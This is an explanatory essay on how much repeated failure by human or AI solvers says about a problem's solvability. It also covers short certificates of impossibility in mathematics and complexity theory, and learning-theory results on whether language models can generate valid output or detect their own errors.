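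Both numbers are hard to obtain for research problems, but there are some rough estimates of p. The research group Epoch AI runs a test called FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a model must produce an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Epoch estimates 10% to 40% of these problems are unsolvable, which puts p between 60% and 90%. After a failed search that had a 10% chance of finding a solution if one exists, the range is 57% to 89%.

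Testing the solver on similar problems with known answers can make S look much too low, because those are problems that somebody was able to solve. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a language model working on a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the program proved 78 of 100 research conjectures whose solutions mathematicians already knew. This gives an S of 0.22, so a failure would lower the estimated chance that a problem can be settled from 50% to 18%. But the program settled only 8 of 236 targets that were listed as open. If half of those can be settled, it succeeded on 8 of 118, which makes S about 0.93, and a failure would lower the estimate only to 48%.

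### Fifty failures

A solver can also try again. If each attempt at a solvable problem independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of fifty failures in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With p at 50%, the formula then gives a probability of about 0.5% that a solution exists, which is low enough for most purposes to treat the problem as unsolvable.

The conclusion changes if some solvable problems are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on half of the solvable problems and 0.001 on the other half. Fifty failures make it very unlikely that the problem is one of the easier ones but are only weak evidence that it isn't one of the harder ones, so the probability that it has a solution is still 32%. Another fifty failures lower it to 31%.

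Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed this pattern in language models in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a subset of the SWE-bench software repairs, one model went from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-competition problems with 10,000 attempts. The gains were steady but slow and usually fitted a power law well, meaning that the quantity of interest changed in proportion to a fixed power of the number of attempts.

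The slow decline seemed odd, because the chance that every attempt at a given problem fails should shrink exponentially with more attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that this chance does shrink exponentially on each problem. The slow decline appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from problems with very low chances of success.

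Let x be the chance that one attempt solves a particular problem. After k attempts, the solver has probably solved the problems where x is well above 1/k and missed those where it is well below, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with x below 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near x = 0 is proportional to xᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for large k. The converse also holds under mild conditions. If all values of x are equally common, b is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If b is 0.3, very hard problems are much more common, and doubling the attempts leaves 2⁻⁰·³, or 81%, of the unsolved problems still unsolved. Halving the unsolved share then takes about ten times as many attempts.

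The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown probabilities, has this shape near zero, and its first parameter is the exponent b. With parameters 0.3 and 2.7, the average chance of success on a first attempt is 10%, the same as in the simple case above. But failures are worth far less:

| Number of failures | Probability of a solution if x is always 0.1 | Probability of a solution if x varies in this way |
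|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 24% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 14% |

A solver needs 44 failures to bring the estimate down to 1% in the first case and more than ten million in the second. The second case takes more because each failure also lowers the average chance that another attempt would succeed if the problem is solvable. After fifty failures, that chance has dropped from 10% to about 0.6%.

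If every solvable problem had at least a 1% chance of being solved per attempt, the unsolved share would eventually fall exponentially and further attempts would be worthwhile. Failures alone cannot show that such a minimum exists. After 10,000 failed attempts, a chance of one in a million looks the same as zero. For such cases, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates of problems the solver sometimes gets right and extend it towards zero. On artificial data with a known exponent, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error. The method assumes that the missed problems lie on the same curve. If some problems are unsolvable, the unsolved share would instead level off at 1 − p, which can be hard to tell from a slow power law over a limited number of attempts.

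Two results from Brown and colleagues show that repeated failure can have very different causes. Eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. The problems have solutions, and Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 school mathematics problems, and it missed that one only because the answer key was wrong. Since the model solved every other problem, its thousands of failures on this one were a good sign that the official answer was wrong.

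In Adamczewski's more recent test, models try to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them. With $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. At that rate, raising spending from $5 to $50 lowers the unresolved share from about 80% to 70%, whereas a power law with exponent 0.3 would have halved it. The comparison is loose, since the money paid for one long attempt rather than many independent ones, and the models were told their budget. Still, a failure at $50 is weak evidence that a model would fail at $500. Four of the successful proofs cost more than $100 each.

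### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the attempts fail independently. In Moalla and colleagues' work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single h1 attempt with a large enough budget succeeded 82.5% of the time on five previously open problems that every system in the comparison had solved at least once. On a sixth, Erdős 125, all sixteen attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent and each as likely to succeed as on the other five problems, the probability of sixteen failures would have been less than one in a trillion. Yet Erdős 125 can be solved, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus found a solution.

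All sixteen attempts in Lean timed out, so they were closer to one failure repeated sixteen times than to sixteen separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, if a hundred mathematicians try the standard method and it cannot work, the last ninety-nine failures add almost no evidence.

### Searching for a proof and a disproof in practice

Searching for both a proof and a disproof is now routine in automated mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method the company had developed for board games. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, some simpler, some more general and some only loosely related. Because nobody has checked whether the variants are true, it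 tries to prove or disprove each one. It learns from the results before returning to the original problem.

AlphaProof Nexus lets the model choose whether to prove or disprove a conjecture. Adamczewski explains that for the integer-sequence conjectures, the theorem to be proved has the form "the conjecture is equivalent to V", where the model can set V to true or false. If it sets V to false and completes the proof, it has disproved the conjecture.

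A search for both a proof and a counterexample can succeed in two ways, so it needs a slightly different formula. Suppose half of 1,000 conjectures are true, and a prover finds proofs for 10% of the true ones and counterexamples for 60% of the false ones. It fails on 450 true conjectures and 200 false ones, so a failure raises the probability that a conjecture is true from 50% to 69%. The direction of the change depends on which kind of success was more likely. If the prover succeeds equally often on true and false conjectures, failure leaves the probability at 50%, however long it searches. A long fruitless search for counterexamples supports a conjecture only if the search would probably have found one if the conjecture were false.

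A failed search is hard to interpret when counterexamples can be large. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the numbers 2ᵏ − k, which begin 1, 2, 5, 12, 27. The conjecture sets a limit on how far one must go in this sequence to find every possible remainder on division by n. In Adamczewski's test, a model showed, at a cost of $56, that the limit fails for n = 550,172.

Moalla and colleagues' system quickly found short disproofs of several statements in a public collection of formal conjectures, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The formal version was false because it lacked a hypothesis. A prover that looked only for proofs would have used its whole search budget on this statement, and its failure would have made the problem look difficult rather than impossible.

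Provers also need a rule for when to stop or start over. In h1, the model works for a limited number of turns and then has to submit its file. If the checker rejects it, a second call to a language model summarizes the verified progress and failed ideas, and the next round starts from that summary. On 100 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 with a summary after every turn, 72 with one after every ten turns, and 60 with one after every 200. Very frequent resets discard useful work, while very long sessions seem to make the model less productive.

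The solver can also restart with no memory of the earlier attempt. On the five Erdős problems, one long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Doing at least as well with three separate attempts cost $202, but repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the best balance between longer attempts and more attempts depends on the problem and is hard to set in advance. One successful run went through 1,123 rounds of summary, and another took 95 hours.

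A model may also give up before its budget runs out. If it stops because it has read that nobody can solve the problem, its failure adds no evidence beyond what people already believed. The instructions in h1 tell the model not to stop merely because a problem is open. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt limited to $150. The detailed instructions also explained the tools and set other rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from telling the model not to give up.

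### What decades of expert failure were worth

When experts have long failed to settle a mathematical question, people often suspect that it cannot be settled. Events in 2026 tested this inference. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and the people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, with the help of internal Claude models.

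Here a solution means a proof or a disproof, so a problem is unsolvable only if the axioms leave it undecided. Suppose someone at the start of 2026 had thought that half of all famous problems were solvable and that experts had already solved 90% of those. The formula gives each problem still open a 9% chance of being solvable, so about nine in a hundred would ever be resolved. At least 32 in a hundred already have been. If p is 50%, experts must have missed at least 47% of the solvable problems.

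Experts could have done much better than that if p were higher. If 90% of famous problems are solvable, experts could have missed only about 5% of the solvable ones and still left a third of the open problems solvable. The same count could therefore come from a weak search, or from a strong search in a field where nearly every problem can be settled. In either case, decades of failure by experts were weak evidence that no proof or disproof exists.

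One might object that experts failed to prove many famous conjectures because those conjectures were false. In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI systems had settled the most famous problems almost entirely through counterexamples, though he also gave examples of difficult proofs. One of these problems was the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that certain polynomial maps can always be undone by another polynomial map. Fortune (2026) reported that it had occupied mathematicians since 1939. Alpöge posted a counterexample on a Sunday in July, and others had verified it by the next morning. The failure to find a proof had therefore been a correct sign that none existed, but mathematicians had spent just as long without finding a counterexample that did exist.

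Counterexamples were a minority of the results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they made up 21% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. The boundary between counterexamples and other results is somewhat arbitrary. Gowers mentions Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Its negation says that every N fails to be such a point, so an N that works is formally a counterexample to the negation, although nobody would describe the theorem that way.

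The number of years a problem has been open is also a poor measure of how hard people have searched, because a problem may go unsolved for decades with very few attempts. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* estimated how many mathematicians had made serious attempts at each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Among Adamczewski's conjectures, 47% concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references, and he thinks most of the conjectures have received little attention.

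A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on a public list of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns about a project that screened 700 problems labelled open on the same list and reported results on 13. These figures don't give a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

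A failed search is also evidence about the limits of the solver used, which later solvers may not share. AlphaProof Nexus left 448 of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures unresolved. Claude Opus 4.8, released about three months after the model that Nexus used, resolved at least 103 of them at a similar cost per solution.

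## When "no" is as easy to prove as "yes"

A solver doesn't have to rely on failed searches if the problem has short certificates of impossibility. Many problems have them, including some that people expected not to.

### Two tables and an odd ring

Suppose a host has two tables and wants to separate every pair of guests who dislike each other. A seating plan that does this proves it can be done. Now suppose Ann and Ben dislike each other, as do Ben and Cal, Cal and Dee, Dee and Eve, and Eve and Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second, Cal at the first, Dee at the second, and Eve at the first with Ann, whom she dislikes. Any such ring with an odd number of people leads to the same contradiction. Inviting more guests doesn't remove it, so naming these five is enough to prove that no plan exists, even for a party of a thousand.

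In graph theory, the guests are vertices, the dislikes are edges, and the host is trying to colour the graph with two colours. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a fast program that always returns either a colouring or an odd ring. It seats one guest, puts everyone in conflict with that guest at the other table, and continues from there, recording who caused each placement. If two people who dislike each other end up at the same table, the program follows the records back from both until the trails meet, which gives an odd ring. A "no" takes about as long to find as a "yes". The host only has to see why an odd ring rules out a plan, and doesn't need to know that every impossible party contains one.

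McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms that prove their own answers in this way. A proof of "no" can be longer than a proof of "yes". To show that a text contains a given word, it is enough to give one position where the word starts. To show that it doesn't, their program lists one mismatched letter for every position where the word could start. That list is about as long as the text, but still easy to check.

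With three tables instead of two, the problem is NP-complete. A seating plan is just as easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every party that cannot be seated.

### Adding up inequalities

Someone has one hour for two tasks that each take at least an hour. If x and y are the hours spent on them, then x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. The last two conditions are equivalent to −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1. Adding all three inequalities cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Any x and y that satisfied all three conditions would also satisfy their sum, so no such x and y exist.

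Sometimes one has to multiply the inequalities by constants before adding them. For x + 2y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1, doubling the last inequality and then adding all three gives 0 ≤ −1. The constants must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that this method never fails. If a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution in real numbers, there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 for which λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Adding the inequalities with these weights cancels the variables and leaves the false statement that 0 is at most a negative number.

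Eliminating the variables one at a time shows why. In the example with the two tasks, x must be at least 1 and at most 1 − y. Such an x exists exactly when 1 ≤ 1 − y, which means y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 1, this gives 1 ≤ 0. Each new inequality is a sum of earlier ones with positive multipliers. If the system has no solution, the elimination must end in a false statement about numbers, and the combined multipliers that derive it from the original inequalities give λ.

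The certificate is also short. If a system of inequalities in n variables has no solution, some n + 1 or fewer of the inequalities already conflict. If a plan with 50 variables and 10,000 conditions is impossible, a planner can prove it by pointing to at most 51 of the conditions. Linear programming algorithms find either a solution or the multipliers in polynomial time.

The lemma applies only to real numbers. The conditions 2x ≤ 1 and 2x ≥ 1 have no whole-number solution, but no multipliers can produce a contradiction from them because x = ½ satisfies both. Deciding whether linear inequalities have a solution in whole numbers is NP-complete. Even when fractions are allowed, though, linear inequalities give short proofs of some claims that looked hard in another form. For example, if eleven pigeons each need at least one place and ten holes each have at most one, adding these conditions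 gives 11 ≤ 10, while resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the same principle.

### Proving that a number has no factors

A number is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it, which is a claim about every possible divisor. Proving that a number is not prime takes only one multiplication, once its factors are known. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got 2⁶⁷ − 1, which mathematicians had once believed to be prime. Finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, tells this story and then shows that every prime also has a certificate, a short proof that it is prime.

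A certificate that p is prime contains a number x for which x^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For each prime q that divides p − 1, x^((p − 1)/q) must leave a different remainder. The certificate also includes certificates for each q, and for the primes they depend on, down to 2.

For p = 11, x = 2 works. The primes that divide 10 are 2 and 5. When divided by 11, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 1, while 2⁵ = 32 leaves 10 and 2² = 4 leaves 4. The remainders of the powers of 2 therefore repeat in a cycle whose length divides 10 but is not 1, 2 or 5. The length must be 10, so every number from 1 to 10 appears as a remainder. None of them can share a factor greater than 1 with 11, because that factor would divide a power of 2 and hence 2¹⁰, which is one more than a multiple of 11. The three remainders are therefore enough to prove that 11 is prime without trying each possible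 divisor.

Pratt proved that a certificate for p needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines, or about 1,300 lines for a 100-digit prime. Many certificates are shorter, such as the one for 474,397,531, which takes 23 lines because 474,397,530 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and the certificate needs to prove only once that 251 is prime. In *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, Wimmer and Noschinski (2013) checked the method itself by computer, and a 2024 update to their work verified primes from two cryptographic standards.

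A short certificate may still be hard to find. Finding Pratt's, for example, requires factoring p − 1. When Pratt published his method, nobody knew a fast and reliable test for primes. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002.

Whether or not a number has a factor below a given limit, its prime factorization gives a short proof of the answer. For example, one can prove that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 82 by writing it as 83 × 97 and certifying that both are prime, because a number has only one prime factorization. Nobody has yet published a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers that finds the factors, so problems like this may be very hard to solve, but proving a "no" is no harder than proving a "yes".

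### Counting what is within reach

With enough memory, it is easy to show that no route leads from one place to another. It is enough to list every place that can be reached from the first and check that no road leads from a place on the list to one that isn't. On a map with a million places, however, the list may have nearly a million entries.

Suppose the checker can remember only a few place names and numbers, and must read the certificate once from beginning to end. NL is the class of problems whose yes answers such a checker can confirm, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The class coNL is the same for no answers. The problem of whether a route exists is in NL, because the checker can follow the route while remembering only the current place. Confirming that no route exists seems to require the whole list. Gao (2016) recalls in *CSE200 Lecture Notes*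 that people had conjectured that NL and coNL were different.

Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved in 1987 that they are equal. According to the course notes *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complement*, Szelepcsényi found his proof as an undergraduate while working through a list of starred problems that included an equivalent open question.

The proof replaces the list with a count. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, from A to C, from B to C and from D to C, and the checker already knows that exactly three places can be reached from A, counting A itself. The certificate gives routes to A (which means staying there), B and C, in alphabetical order so that the checker can tell that no place appears twice. That accounts for all three reachable places, and D is not among them, so D cannot be reached. The checker only had to remember the current place, the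 last one confirmed and a running total.

The certificate must also prove the count, which it does by allowing one more road at a time. With no roads, only A is within reach, so the count is 1. With at most one road, the certificate gives routes to B and C. To rule out D, it lists every place in the previous count, here just A, so the checker can check that no road leads from there to D. The checker compares the length of this list with the previous count to confirm that nothing is missing. The new count is 3. It stays at 3 when a second road is allowed, so no other place is within reach. The checker can discard each count once it has the next.

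A "no" still takes longer to read because its certificate repeats routes many times. On a map with n places, the certificate can run to about n⁴ steps, whereas a route needs fewer than n. But checking it takes hardly any more memory. Immerman, in *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complementation*, proved the same for every larger memory limit, but left open whether we could learn anything about time limits from the method. Applying it to satisfiability in the obvious way fails, because a list covering all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables would be exponentially long.

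### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

If all certificates are exponentially long, a checker with limited time cannot read them. In the 1980s, computer scientists began studying what such a checker, called the verifier, could learn by questioning a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince it of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes the chance of error as small as one likes.

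Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that this helps with the hardest problems in coNP, contrary to what theorists had generally believed. The core of their method, now called the sumcheck protocol, lets a verifier confirm the sum of a huge number of values without computing them.

Take the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y", which no assignment satisfies. The protocol turns it into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The result is

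g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

If x and y are each 0 or 1, g is 1 when the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't. The sum of g over the four assignments is the number of satisfying assignments, and the prover claims that it is 0. The two sides count modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments, say 101, so that a positive count can't turn into 0. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover picks this number and sends a short proof that it is prime.

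In the first round, the prover leaves x open and sums only over y, which gives g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x − x². The verifier evaluates this at x = 0 and x = 1 and adds the results to get 0, as claimed. It then picks a random number for x, for example 3. Since x − x² is −6 at x = 3, the prover must now show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = −6.

In the second round, the prover sends g(3, y), which is −6 + 10y − 4y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −6 and 0, which add up to −6 as required. The verifier picks a random y, for example 5, where this polynomial is −56. It can check this without help by putting 3 and 5 into the original formula for g. This gives (3 + 5 − 15) × (−2) × (−4) = −56, so the verifier accepts.

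Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 1. It can't send x − x² in the first round, because the values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 1. It has to send another polynomial, such as 1 − x². Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, so they will almost certainly differ at the verifier's random x. At x = 3 the false polynomial gives −8 instead of −6, and the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = −8. It must send another false polynomial in the second round, and this time the verifier computes the true value of g itself. The prover succeeds only if the polynomials agree at one of the two random numbers, which happens with probability at most 4/101. With a prime of about 10¹⁸, that falls to at most about 4 in 10¹⁸. For the same reason, a prover is very unlikely to convince the verifier that a satisfiable formula has no solution.

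The prover must send each polynomial before it knows the random number. If it knew that x would be 3, it could send x² − 6x + 3. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, and its value at 3 is the true one, −6, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. Unlike a certificate, a written record of the conversation therefore convinces only those who trust that the verifier chose its numbers at random and didn't reveal them early.

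A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds instead of two. Lund and colleagues note that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for every problem in coNP, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of ever larger classes built on NP, and most theorists think its collapse is unlikely.

The course notes *Lecture Notes 22* date their result to 13 December 1989 and Adi Shamir's extension of it to 26 December. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time. A machine that solves such a problem can also solve the opposite one by swapping yes and no at the end. So whenever "yes"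 answers to a problem have interactive proofs, the "no" answers have them too.

Interactive proofs save work only for the verifier. To compute the first polynomial for a formula with 100 variables, the prover's obvious method is to sum over 2⁹⁹ assignments. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, points out that the original constructions need such powerful provers, which limits their use in practice. If the honest prover has to run in polynomial time, interactive proofs exist only for problems that the verifier could have solved alone in polynomial time, though they can still save the verifier a lot of work. For example, Goldreich describes a proof that no t people in a network all know one another. For any fixed t, the prover takes polynomial time, while the verifier's time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

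### Flaws that take a few lines to show

The flaws in ill-posed questions are often easy to prove. If a question gives a rectangle sides of 3 and 4 and an area of 15, the line 3 × 4 = 12 proves the contradiction. Longer word problems often come down to linear equations. Suppose a pen and a notebook cost 5, a notebook and a ruler cost 6, and a pen, two notebooks and a ruler cost 12. Adding the first two prices gives 11 for the same goods, not 12. McConnell and colleagues show that Gaussian elimination, the school method of removing one unknown after another, can always find either a solution or a combination of the equations that is contradictory.

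It can be even easier to prove that a premise is missing, because two cases that fit the given information but have different answers are enough. For example, a 9 by 1 rectangle and a 5 by 5 rectangle both have a perimeter of 20 but different areas, so the perimeter doesn't determine the area. Similarly, two different completed grids show that a Sudoku puzzle is flawed, whereas showing that it has only one solution requires ruling out every other grid.

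Complexity theory alone therefore cannot explain why a model misses such flaws. Demonstrating the flaw takes a few lines and little computation, but the solver may have no reason to look for it. Someone asked for the perimeter of the rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 can add up the sides to get 14 without using the stated area. Checking that area would take one multiplication, but finding the perimeter doesn't require it.

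Other contradictions, such as the one in the altered competition problem about the number 5694, appear only after the solver has worked through most of the problem, but the last step is easy to check.

Some questions are easy to state, but nobody knows a short proof of the answer. Schur's problem with five colours and the numbers up to 161 fits in a sentence, but the known proof that no valid colouring exists fills petabytes. The equation a⁵ + b⁵ = c⁵ is also easy to state, but proving that it has no solution in positive whole numbers takes a substantial theorem. No general formula can give the maximum length of proof a question might need, because a program could then search all proofs up to that length and decide questions that Turing showed to be undecidable.

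McConnell and colleagues make a similar distinction for programs. Many programs assume something about their input, for example that three given lengths form a triangle. A "strongly certifying" algorithm always stops and proves either that its answer is right or that the input breaks the assumption. If asked for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 10, it could return 3 + 4 < 10 as proof that no such triangle exists. Some problems have no such algorithm, such as counting the steps a program takes before it stops, assuming that it does stop. An algorithm that could always recognize when that assumption is false would solve the halting problem.

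A question can also rest on a false assumption about the world, which no calculation can expose. "Which woman was president of the United States in the twentieth century?" has no answer, but a solver needs historical records to show this. A count helps here, as it does with the roads. Someone who knows that 18 people held the office in that century can prove that none was a woman by naming 18 men.

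A short demonstration that a question is flawed doesn't always show that the flaw matters. "How long does a ball take to fall 20 metres?" has different answers on the Earth and on the Moon. These two examples show that the question lacks information, but most people would still answer "about two seconds". Whether the missing information makes the question ill-posed depends on what the asker takes for granted.

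## Whether judging answers is harder to learn than producing them

A checker can use a certificate of impossibility only if it knows the rules. A language model has to learn from examples which statements are right, and theorems about this kind of learning seem to conflict. Kalai and colleagues proved that producing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that, in one setting, a learner can always learn to produce valid statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues showed in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) that a learner in the same setting often cannot learn to detect errors.

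### Turning a generator into a judge

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, and use the language model itself as a judge. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They proved that

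err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv (for "Is it valid?") is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts.

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts many errors, the model often produces them. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and δ is small, then about 30% of the model's output is also statements that the judge rejects. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest are errors. The factor of 2 comes from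 each kind of mistake affecting only half of the test.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it has never read about, and in the training text a date always follows such a question. The model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects every reply, including the two valid ones. It therefore gets half of the test wrong, and δ is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

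If the model always replies "I don't know", the judge accepts that reply. The reply makes up all of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ is 1 and the inequality allows an error rate of zero. But the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because if the accepted statements were too common or too rare in the model's output compared with the training text, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor would make the model fit that text better.

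For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, one can estimate a base model's error rate from its training text. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than this minimum, so the minimum could not be much higher.

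A model can also make errors because it is too simple. A program that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" is more than two words back. If sentences with "she" and "he" are equally common, the program must be wrong at least half the time.

### Producing valid numbers without knowing the rule

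Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a game based on E. Mark Gold's work from 1967. A "language" is any set of strings, such as all true statements or all even numbers. An opponent secretly picks a target from a known list of languages and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each one, the learner outputs a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target.

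Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are right, and it doesn't have to know when they have become right. As *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, the game involves no probabilities and sets no limit on the learner's computing power. If a task is impossible in this game, it is therefore because the learner lacks information, whereas in the consistent reasoning paradox the limit is computation.

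For example, the list could contain the set of all integers and, for each n from 0 up, the set of integers from −n up. A generator can output positive numbers that the opponent has not yet revealed. Every language on the list contains all the positive numbers, so the generator never makes an error and never needs to identify the target language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A generator can fail if it simply uses the first language on the list that fits the examples. If the set of all integers comes first, it fits any examples, so the generator might keep producing numbers below −3 when the target is the integers from −3 up.

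They instead look for languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. These form a chain in which each language contains the next. The target eventually joins the chain and stays in it, and every later language in the chain lies inside the target. The generator considers one more language at each step and uses the last one in the chain so far. In the integer example, if the lowest number revealed so far is −7, the generator settles on the integers from −7 up once it has considered enough of the list. If the target is all integers, this is the wrong language, but every number in it is still valid.

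The guarantee does not extend to uncountable collections. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, showed that for some of these collections no generator can stop making errors, though the share of errors can approach zero. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection on which that rate is the lowest a generator can guarantee. In the worst case, the opponent can keep a given generator from ever producing a valid string.

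### Why correct examples do not expose errors

The detector studied by Karbasi and colleagues receives the same correct examples and can check whether a model can output a given string. After each example it must report whether the model can produce errors, and from some point on every report must be right. Suppose the model can output any integer. Then it can produce errors for every target language on the list except the set of all integers.

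An opponent who knows how the detector works can defeat it with a strategy that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use against learners that try to name the target. She first reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If she continued forever, the target would be the integers from 0 up, so the detector must eventually report errors. When it does, she reveals −1 and continues upwards from where she stopped. The target could now be the integers from −1 up, so the detector must eventually report errors again. She then reveals −2, and so on.

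If at some stage the detector never reports errors again, she keeps counting upwards. The target then has a lowest number and the model makes errors, so the detector is wrong from then on. If the detector always reports errors again, she eventually reveals every integer. The target is then the set of all integers and the model makes no errors, but the detector has reported errors infinitely often. So no detector works for every target on the list.

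If −8 has not appeared, the detector cannot determine whether it is invalid or the opponent will reveal it later. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to examples drawn at random. In that case, the detector has no access to the probabilities, so it cannot determine whether a missing number is invalid or just rare.

Removing just the set of all integers from the list makes detection possible, because the target then always has a lowest number. The detector can guess that this is the lowest number revealed so far, and the guess is right once the true lowest number has appeared. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the general condition for naming the target, which is that every language on the list must have a finite set of members that no smaller language inside it fully contains. For the integers from −3 up, the set containing only −3 is enough. The set of all integers has no such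 finite set, because the integers from any finite set's lowest number up also contain that whole set.

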